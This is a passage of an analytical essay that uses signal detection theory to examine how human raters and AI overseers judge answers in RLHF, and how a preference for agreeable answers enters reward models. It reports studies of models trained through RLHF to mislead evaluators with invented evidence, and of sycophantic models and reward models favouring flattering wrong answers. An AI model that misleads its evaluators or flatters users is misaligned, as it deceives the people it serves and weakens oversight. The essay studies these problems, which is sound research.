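Longer traces made the overseers stricter. This helped very little because they already caught nearly every flawed answer. Whether their sensitivity stayed the same is less certain. The 1.4% represents four accepted answers out of about 285 flawed ones, and overseers accepted none when they saw a detailed trace. If they had accepted four there too, d' would have been about 1.9 instead of 2.66. A study with errors that are harder to catch would give a better estimate.

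The overseers also differed greatly in how much the trace lowered their acceptance of correct answers. With unlabelled excerpts, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b accepted 42% of correct answers without a trace and 4% with the longest one. For two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, acceptance fell from 78% to 70% and from 74% to 63%. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not identify the restaurant a review described. Labelling the excerpts eliminated this reason and cut the odds of a wrong rejection to about a third. In the three most affected models, longer traces still increased wrong rejections even with labels, often because the reviews did not positively confirm one of the requirements.

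The study therefore doesn't support extending findings about people's wishes to AI judges. It does show that a developer who replaces human raters with models can still have a problem with the acceptance criterion, which may be too strict.

### How users rate assistants that agree

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, people rated AI responses that did or did not take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the largest. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI response that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives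 with a version of GPT-4o. The model was instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants gave the agreeing version higher average ratings in both experiments:

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in its competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
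| Trust in its morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People who discussed their own conflict with the agreeing version also thought they had been more in the right than people who used the disagreeing version, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The two groups described their versions as objective or fair about equally often. These results suggest that the first group believed the welcome verdict and did not merely enjoy it. But Cheng and colleagues compared the two groups only with each other. An unwelcome verdict may have moved people just as far in the other direction, in which case both groups were simply following the AI.

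We cannot calculate d' or c from either experiment. In the imagined disputes, if we use the forum's verdict as the answer key, every agreeing response was incorrect and every disagreeing one was correct. Without pleasing responses that were correct and unwelcome ones that were incorrect, we cannot determine whether people accept pleasing answers too readily or cannot tell which answers are right. The conversations about real conflicts had no answer key, and the disagreeing version condemned people who may have behaved well.

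Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did measure accuracy, but in a separate task. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also used the model without such instructions. They first tested how often each version ended with the correct answer when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

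| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 82% |
| No special instructions | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% |

Participants were least satisfied with the objective version. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. But participants never saw the answers on which Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, and the policy questions had no correct answers to accept or reject. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written, and the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the final email.

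More agreement did not always earn higher ratings. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read about personal and workplace conflicts and rated responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings were higher for neutral or affirmative responses than for critical ones, but fell for openly sycophantic ones. These results suggest that people mark down criticism more consistently than they reward extra flattery. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, so they cannot separate these two effects.

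People can also prefer an agreeing assistant without thinking its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

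None of these experiments measured whether participants could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They show that agreement can raise approval, which is enough to concern a developer who trains on approval, but not which part of the rater's judgement changed. Analyses of preference datasets and a crowd-worker test by Sharma and colleagues concern choices between responses, which require a different calculation.

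### Pleasing is not the same as persuasive

A rater may accept an answer because they want it to be correct or because it is well argued. Whether an answer is pleasing depends on the rater. A landlord will be pleased to read that landlords may keep a deposit, and a tenant will be disappointed, but a confident tone or an invented statistic could persuade both. Persuasion can change d', c or both even when the rater has no wish for a particular answer, so an increase in false alarms is not necessarily evidence of wishful judgement.

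*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how much confident wording can affect raters' judgments. Hosking and colleagues instructed several models to write cautiously or assertively, without telling the raters. The answers were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, in which the raters had no obvious stake. The raters marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to check using Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked a sample to estimate the true error rates.

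The first two columns below are their results, excluding refusals, and the others are our calculations. Raters reported errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, but 24.6% contained one. Even if every report was right, raters caught only 9% of the errors (2.2/24.6) and accepted the other 91%.

| Style | Raters reported an error | Answers with an error | Incorrect answers accepted (at least) | c if d' is 1 |
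|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% | −1.2 |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% | −1.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% | −2.0 |

Overall rates like these are not enough to estimate d' and c separately, so the last column assumes a d' of 1 throughout. Under that assumption, a falling criterion could account for the whole pattern. A loss of sensitivity alone could not plausibly do so, because with c held constant the figures would require a d' above 4 for cautious answers, which is far too high for such a difficult task. Sensitivity may still have fallen too.

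The exact values deserve little weight because Hosking and colleagues checked only about 60 answers in each style and combined several raters' votes on each answer, which can hide errors that only one rater noticed. The direction of the shift is clear, but it could have happened without any rater wanting the assertive answers to be correct. Confident wording may have made all of them seem better supported, which lowers c in the same way as a wish would.

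Showing the model's reasoning may have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted 58.5% of AI answers as correct, and 43.6% of those were wrong. People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 64.5%, of which 41.9% were wrong. As a share of all answers, wrong acceptances rose from 25.5% to 27.0% (0.585 × 0.436 and 0.645 × 0.419), and correct acceptances rose from 33.0% to 37.5%. If half the answers were correct in both conditions, people who saw the full trace would have been more lenient (c of −0.39 rather than −0.22) and slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (d' of 0.57 rather than 0.39). The AI overseers, by contrast, became stricter when they saw longer traces.

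### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Persuasion can also reduce sensitivity. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of outputs from models before and after they were trained with reinforcement learning. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check it. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

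Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but evaluators accepted many more incorrect outputs.

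Wen and colleagues report the false alarm rate F, the overall error rate E and the rise in the approval rate A. We can estimate the hit rate from these. If w is the share of outputs that are incorrect, then

A = (1 − w)H + wF

E = (1 − w)(1 − H) + wF

and adding them gives A + E = 1 − w + 2wF. If training leaves w unchanged, the rise in A + E must equal 2w times the rise in F. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, errors by 14.4 and false alarms by 18.3, so w = 28.7/36.6 = 0.78. Before training, F was 29.6% and E was 31.3%. Wrongly accepted programs therefore made up 0.78 × 0.296, or 23%, of all programs, and wrongly rejected ones made up the remaining 8%. Since 22% of programs were correct, evaluators missed about 37% of these and accepted 63%.

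| Task and reward | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 56% → 47% | 41% → 65% | 0.4 → −0.5 | 0.0 → −0.2 |
| Questions, general preferences | 62% → 64% | 47% → 70% | 0.4 → −0.2 | −0.1 → −0.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 63% → 62% | 30% → 48% | 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.1 → −0.1 |

False alarms rose sharply while hits stayed about the same or fell, so sensitivity dropped in all three cases, as it also does if we assume that half the outputs were correct. A negative d' means that evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones. These are estimates, because Wen and colleagues measured F only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

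The criterion, c, also fell, but the evaluators need not have become more lenient. c is measured from the midpoint between the curves for correct and incorrect outputs. If training moves only the curve for incorrect outputs towards stronger evidence, the midpoint moves half as far, and c falls by that amount even if the cut-off stays in the same place. With general preferences as the reward, for example, z(F) rose by 0.61 while z(H) barely changed, and c fell by about 0.3.

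The evaluators' comments fit this explanation. After training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Incorrect programs more often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540), so they did not check less. They also earned more for correct verdicts and had no reason to want a particular program to work.

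Researchers could separate this kind of persuasion from wishing by applying the random-stakes design for written claims to AI answers. People with opposite wishes would judge identical answers, so writing quality could not explain a difference between their criteria. Repeating the test with assertive versions of the same answers could then show whether confident wording strengthens the effect of a wish or only adds a separate effect.

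## What does a shifted criterion predict for ratings and pairwise comparisons?

Giving a single answer a thumbs-up is close to the yes-or-no judgement in signal detection theory, so a rater's wish for a pleasing answer can shift the criterion, the threshold for accepting an answer. But developers mostly train on comparisons, where the rater must pick one of two answers and has no such criterion. To predict how the wish affects preference data, we need to work out what corresponds to a shifted criterion in these comparisons.

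### Thumbs and rating scales

A five-point scale has four cut-offs. Suppose a rater has a d' of 1, and the cut-offs for neutral answers lie 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint. Suppose also that the rater lowers all four by 0.5 for pleasing answers and raises them by 0.5 for unwelcome ones. The average ratings are then:

| | Unwelcome | Neutral | Pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
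| Correct answer | 3.00 | 3.48 | 3.93 |
| Incorrect answer | 2.07 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

The rater still gives correct answers higher ratings within each column, but a pleasing wrong answer gets the same average rating as an unwelcome correct one.

Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings have two cut-offs, because users can also click nothing. Suppose the same rater clicks thumbs-up only on answers worth a 5 and thumbs-down only on answers worth a 1. Among neutral incorrect answers, 2% get a thumbs-up and 16% a thumbs-down, so 13% of the clicks are positive. Among pleasing incorrect answers, 7% get each, so half of the clicks are positive. The shift is the same as before, but its effect is larger because only extreme reactions lead to a click.

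In this example, half of the clicks on unwelcome correct answers are thumbs-down, compared with 13% for neutral correct ones. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which may still be true of most answers.

### From a threshold to a bonus

Ratings matter less in training than comparisons. Lambert explains in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers usually keep ratings only as additional information. Some comparison scales allow a tie, but the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude forced raters to favour one response.

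Psychologists often call forced choice "bias-free", as Landy notes, because participants can't lean towards "yes" when it isn't an option. They can still lean towards one position, such as the second of two pictures. Shuffling the order of the answers evens out this position bias, but it doesn't remove the effect of a rater's wish for a pleasing answer, because the rater favours that answer in either position.

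One way to apply the criterion to pairwise comparisons is to assume that the rater compares how far each answer exceeds the threshold they would have used for it alone. Lowering the threshold for the pleasing answer by 0.5 then has the same effect as adding 0.5 to its evidence. If the rater also raises the threshold for the unwelcome answer by 0.5, the pleasing answer gains 1.0 in total. This advantage, which we can call the bonus, w, equals the difference between the two thresholds.

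Whether the whole shift carries over to pairwise comparisons depends on its cause. An evidence bias carries over because it makes the pleasing answer seem better supported in any task. A payoff carries over only if it rewards choosing the pleasing answer. For example, wanting to go home early lowers an annotator's criterion for accepting single answers. In a comparison, it gives the pleasing answer no bonus, because choosing either answer is equally quick.

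A rater who expects the pleasing answer to be correct, without wishing for it, also gives it a bonus. If exactly one of the two answers is correct, an ideal rater's bonus is the natural logarithm of the odds, judged before reading, that the pleasing answer is correct, divided by d'. A rater with a d' of 1 who expects the pleasing answer to be correct 62% of the time should give it a bonus of 0.5.

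Ratings and choices can also conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites classic experiments in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number. A bonus calculated from thresholds is therefore a prediction that researchers need to check against real choices.

### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics of pairwise comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). One of his examples is comparing handwriting samples. A judge's impression of each sample's excellence varies around a typical level from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever sample seems better at the time. If the two impressions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2.

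Suppose a correct answer is better than an incorrect one by d', and the incorrect one is pleasing. The rater chooses the incorrect answer with probability

P = Φ[(w − d')/√2]

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion. With a d' of 1 and no bonus, the rater makes the wrong choice 24% of the time, which agrees with the area of 0.76 under the ROC curve. A bonus of 0.5 raises this to 36%, a bonus of 1 to 50%, and a bonus of 1.5 to 64%.

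The headline studies allow a rough estimate of the effect on pairwise choices. Hubeny and colleagues' participants had a d' of 0.52 for political headlines, and their thresholds for congenial and uncongenial headlines differed by 0.66. If that whole difference acted as a bonus for the congenial headline, people choosing between a congenial false headline and an uncongenial true one would pick the false one 54% of the time, compared with 36% without the bonus. For the vaccine statements, with a d' of 1.21 and a difference of 0.90, the figure would rise from 20% to 41%. These percentages are estimates, since nobody has asked those participants to make such choices.

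Comparisons do reduce bias from a rater's mood. Thurstone notes that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both samples, so the mood has little effect on which one wins. This may help explain why the five art experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them one at a time. But raters who share a wish for a pleasing answer will also agree with one another, so agreement is not evidence that the wish adds no bonus.

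Comparisons may even be more vulnerable than ratings to features that favour one answer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges and found that distracting features, such as assertive wording, changed their choices between two answers more often than the scores they gave each answer separately. When two answers are nearly equal, a small bonus for such a feature can decide the result. The study did not test people, who may respond differently.

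### Why a reward model learns the bonus as quality

Reward models usually rely on a similar model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to statistical software, explains, each competitor has an ability score, and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. In a reward model, the competitors are answers and the scores are rewards:

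ln[P(y₁ beats y₂) / P(y₂ beats y₁)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The guide also shows how to separate an unfair advantage from ability. In data on seven baseball teams, adding a term for playing at home gives the home team 0.30 on this scale, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.35. The remaining scores describe the teams' abilities without home advantage. The two can be separated because the data record which team was at home in each game.

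A wish gives the pleasing answer something like home advantage, but preference data do not normally record which answer pleased the rater. A correct answer that is better by 1, competing against a pleasing answer with a bonus of 0.5, wins exactly as often as a correct answer that is better by 0.5 when there is no bonus. A reward model trained on the choices alone has no way to tell these cases apart, so it counts the bonus as quality. With enough data to fit the choices exactly, its scores would differ as follows:

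| Bonus (w) | Rater picks the pleasing wrong answer | Reward for the correct answer minus reward for the pleasing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 64% | −0.57 |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each rater adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer, and that the differences between these biases are random and average zero. The distribution assumed for those differences determines whether the result is Bradley and Terry's model or Thurstone's. If most raters favour pleasing answers, the average is no longer zero, and the surplus becomes part of the reward.

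Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model mainly needs to rank answers correctly. By that standard, a bonus of 0.5 does little harm when the quality gap is 1, because the correct answer still has the higher reward. A bonus of 1.5 would reverse the order, as would a bonus of 0.5 if the quality gap were only 0.3.

Collecting more labels does not remove the bias from a shifted criterion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about raters whose preferences change under stress. If stress affects 20% of the labels and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response, the overall preference moves by 3 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper offers no evidence that stress has this effect, but the same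 arithmetic applies to a rater's wish for a pleasing answer.

A developer could isolate the bonus for pleasing answers by measuring the feature that earns it. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry model of users' votes. Length had the largest effect, and some models changed rank considerably once the analysis controlled for style. A similar term could record whether an answer agrees with the user. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, and agreement raises the same problem because users are often right. Without an answer key, the new term would combine the bonus for pleasing answers with the credit for correct ones.

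Adjusting for each rater's general strictness would not be enough either, because it cannot capture a wish that favours different answers on different questions. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a mental healthcare dataset, made this kind of adjustment by fitting an offset and a slope for each expert, partly because some may be stricter than others.

### When voting helps

Companies sometimes collect several labels for the same pair and keep the majority's choice. With a d' of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, a single rater picks the pleasing wrong answer 36% of the time. A majority of five independent raters with the same bonus picks it about 25% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 8%. With a bonus of 1.5, the error rate rises from 64% for one rater to 75% for five and 92% for 25. Voting reduces random variation, so the more popular answer wins more often, whether or not it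 is correct.

Majority labels also exaggerate the reward that the model learns. At a bonus of 1.5, a reward model trained on individual choices would give the pleasing answer an advantage of 0.57, while one trained on the majority choices of five raters would give it an advantage of 1.08.

Adding raters who don't share the wish can help more than adding raters who do. Suppose 20% of a pool give the pleasing answer a bonus of 1.5 and the rest give it none. A random rater picks the pleasing wrong answer 32% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 19% of the time. If we fitted Thurstone's model to this pool as if all its raters were alike, we would infer a bonus of about 0.34, which no rater in the pool gives. Thurstone warned that the model may fail for a group divided by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen".

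The calculations for five and 25 raters assume that their random errors are independent. Raters who share training or working conditions may make the same mistakes, and voting cancels out fewer of these. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average preference less certain but does not by itself bias it.

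### Predictions and rival explanations

The bonus leads to seven predictions, but three other accounts lead to some of the same ones. Raters may be unable to tell which answer is correct (low sensitivity). They may expect the user's view to be correct without wishing it were. Or they may like a warm and polite tone, whatever the answer claims. The table lists what each of these three accounts predicts if raters have no wish for a pleasing answer.

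| Prediction of the bonus | Low sensitivity | Honest expectation | Liking for politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in mixed pairs | No, errors occur in all close comparisons | Same | Only if the two tones differ |
| Pleasing wrong answers win more often as questions get harder | Same, but only up to 50% | Same | Same |
| The effect is stronger when the rater shares the user's belief | Partly, if these raters know less | Same | No |
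| Agreement has an advantage on both sides of a dispute | No | Same, if users rate answers to their own prompts | Same |
| Unwelcome corrections lose more than half the time | No | Same | Same, if corrections are colder |
| Voting makes errors more common once the bonus exceeds the quality gap | No, voting helps or has no effect | Same | Same |
| Overall accuracy hardly moves | No, it falls | Same, or it rises if the expectation is sound | Same |

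The effect should appear in mixed pairs, where one response endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If both endorse it or both correct it, the bonus cancels out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* likewise finds that only mixed pairs can create a difference in reward between agreement and correction. A dataset in which few users state a mistaken belief could therefore show almost no average effect, even if raters strongly favour agreement when a user does state one.

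This is also why an overall accuracy check would reveal little. Suppose the pleasing answer is correct in half of the pairs where only one answer agrees with the user. With a d' of 1, a bonus of 0.5 raises accuracy from 76% to 86% when the pleasing answer is correct and lowers it to 64% when it is incorrect, so average accuracy falls only to 75%. Even a bonus of 1.5 would lower overall accuracy by just one point if such pairs made up a tenth of the data. If raters were lenient because they correctly expected the pleasing answer to be right more often, say in 62% of these pairs, the 0.5 bonus would raise accuracy on them to 77%.

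Low sensitivity is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a single number represents the rater's commitment. At 1 the rater follows the usual model, and at 0 the rater chooses at random. Lowering this number moves every preference probability towards 50%, but never past it. If raters reliably choose the wrong answer more than half the time, low sensitivity alone can't explain it. The cause could be a wish for a pleasing answer, but it could also be a sincere misconception or more persuasive writing in the wrong answer.

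When the error rate is below 50%, researchers also need pairs in which the user is right. Let H be the share of pairs in which raters choose the pleasing answer when it is correct, and F the share in which they choose it when it is incorrect. Then

d' = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

w = [z(H) + z(F)]/√2

These formulas are the counterparts of those for sensitivity and the criterion. If H is 86% and F is 36%, for example, d' is 1 and w is 0.5. A dataset in which the agreeing response is always wrong provides only F, so it can't distinguish these raters from raters with no bonus and a d' of 0.5, who would also have an F of 36%.

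Harder questions offer a way to study the cause of the bonus, although every account predicts more errors on them. As with the criterion, an evidence bias might add the same amount at every difficulty, and so might a liking for politeness, while the bonus from a payoff or an expectation should grow as d' falls. The table shows how often the pleasing wrong answer would win if both kinds of bonus were 0.5 at a d' of 1:

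| Sensitivity (d') | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Bonus that grows as d' falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| 1 | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 50% | 64% |

The difference is clear only on hard questions, and a wish that affects vague evidence more than clear evidence would blur it.

Who writes the prompt should also matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that training produces more sycophantic models when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief in the prompt. It also notes that raters may prefer a response because it supports the user, even when they do not share the user's belief. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same pairs of responses to people who hold the belief and people who do not. A bonus from the rater's own wish should mostly disappear in the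 second group, while a preference for supportive responses should remain.

Another test is to show the same rater both sides of a dispute. Suppose one user claims a diet works and another claims it doesn't. A rater who wants the diet to work should favour the response that endorses the diet in both cases, and so should a rater who expects it to work. A rater who favours agreement with both users is probably responding to politeness or support, or treating each user's statement as evidence. But if users rate answers to their own prompts, agreement can score higher on both sides in the combined data even though each user favours only one side.

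Tone alone can have a considerable effect. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of responses and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. If the responses were otherwise equally good, the 64% win rate would correspond to a bonus of about 0.5. But models that write cheerfully could also give better answers. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

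Researchers could test whether tone explains why corrections lose by writing a warm and a blunt version of each endorsement and each correction. If tone is the reason, a warm correction should do as well as a warm endorsement, and better when raters can see that the correction is right. If the reason is that raters want the claim to be true, even a warm correction should remain at a disadvantage.

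Honest expectation is the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because it leads to nearly all the same predictions. Telling raters that the user is right in exactly half of the pairs would reduce its influence, but some raters may not believe this or may not apply it to their own opinions. A pairwise version of the random-stakes design for written claims would be more convincing. A random draw would decide which of two conflicting answers earns the rater money if correct, so a preference for that answer would have to come from the stake.

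## Do real preference datasets show the predicted pattern?

In most of the preference datasets that researchers have examined, raters slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, though the size of this preference varies greatly between datasets. Its cause is hard to establish because none of these datasets records whether the rater wanted the user's claim to be true, and researchers have mostly relied on language models to judge whether the claim was true.

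### Agreement as one feature among many

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran the first large test. They drew 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers for Anthropic chose the more helpful of two responses. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response had more of each of 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

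P(A is preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ converts the total from log odds to a probability. The model initially assumes that every weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. After fitting, it correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

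No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although assertiveness was more predictive in some checks. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances. If agreement adds the full six points, an agreeing response beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of √2 × z(0.56) = 0.21. The difference between the thresholds for congenial and uncongenial political headlines was about three times as large as this bonus.

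The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right, wrong or expressing a taste. A rater should prefer a reply that offers a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe, because it matches the user's preferences. So the result shows that raters favor agreement on average, but not that they favor it when the user is mistaken.

### Answers to other people's misconceptions

In a second experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the user was always wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from an existing set of trick questions and a podcast on health fads, and GPT-4 generated the rest, which one of the researchers checked. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In every prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowd workers without internet access then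 chose between a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and a reply that convincingly agreed.

The workers generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This result mainly tests sensitivity, although it looks like the predicted pattern. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and nobody asked whether the workers shared them. Some probably did, since the hardest level includes the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches of any US state. But a worker who believes this has little reason to want it to be true. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, because each had the highest reward model score out of 4,096 attempts.

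The same study tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but at the hardest level they still scored below the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also instructed a model to agree, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always picked a truthful reply if there was one, would have selected a sycophantic reply only about 25% of the time. The reward model selected fewer sycophantic replies when the user began the conversation by asking for truthful answers. It had therefore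 learned to detect some of the errors, but gave them too little weight by default.

Stronger optimisation against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 ordinary replies, the chosen replies adopted fewer of the user's wrong answers and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more flattering feedback on texts they liked. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage.

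### Counting agreement only where correction was due

Bhattacharjee and colleagues assessed the user's claim before the response. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each claim's validity and scored each response's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grading method matched human labels on about 92% of 299 test items and 93% of another 99.

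The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is a collection of four-way comparisons by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. We calculated the last column, which leaves out ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Untied pairs won by the more agreeable response |
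|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Two other graders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also found positive gaps in all three datasets, of 7 to 10 points in the first two and 1.5 to 3.4 in the third. But any two graders picked the same response as more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of pairs, so the averages are more trustworthy than the label on any single pair.

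Raters who cared only about correctness would favour agreement when the user is right and disfavour it when the user is wrong. The gaps for particular kinds of claim, again in percentage points, do not follow this rule consistently:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
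| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gap was smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but larger in Chatbot Arena. A user there might, for example, announce a plan to post fake reviews as revenge on a landlord, then vote for the response that approves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show only categories with more than 100 comparisons. Even with exactly 100, half of them ties, the margin of error on the 23.4 would be about 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the language model's verdict on a moral question is more open to dispute than its verdict on a fact, and voters may have sincerely disagreed with it.

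Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. They add that such data could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

### Estimating the bonus

A tactful correction gets a higher agreeability score than a blunt one, although neither endorses the mistake. A stricter measure flags only inappropriate agreement. Preferred responses were flagged more often than rejected ones, by 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

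These differences look negligible partly because both responses had the same flag in at least 80% of pairs. About 13% to 20% of pairs are mixed, and a bonus for pleasing answers should appear in those. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also flag the opposite fault, inappropriate pushback, where a response wrongly challenges the user. Together, the two results give the rates needed for the pairwise formulas: F is the share of pairs in which raters chose the response that wrongly agreed, and H is the share in which they avoided the one that wrongly objected.

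| Dataset | F | H | d' | Bonus (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 59% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In HH-RLHF, for example, only the preferred response was flagged for inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response in 6.4%, so F is 8.8/(8.8 + 6.4), or 58%. On these estimates, raters in all three datasets gave agreement a bonus, and their choices depended only weakly on whether the user was right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the response that wrongly agreed won more than half the time, which low sensitivity alone cannot explain.

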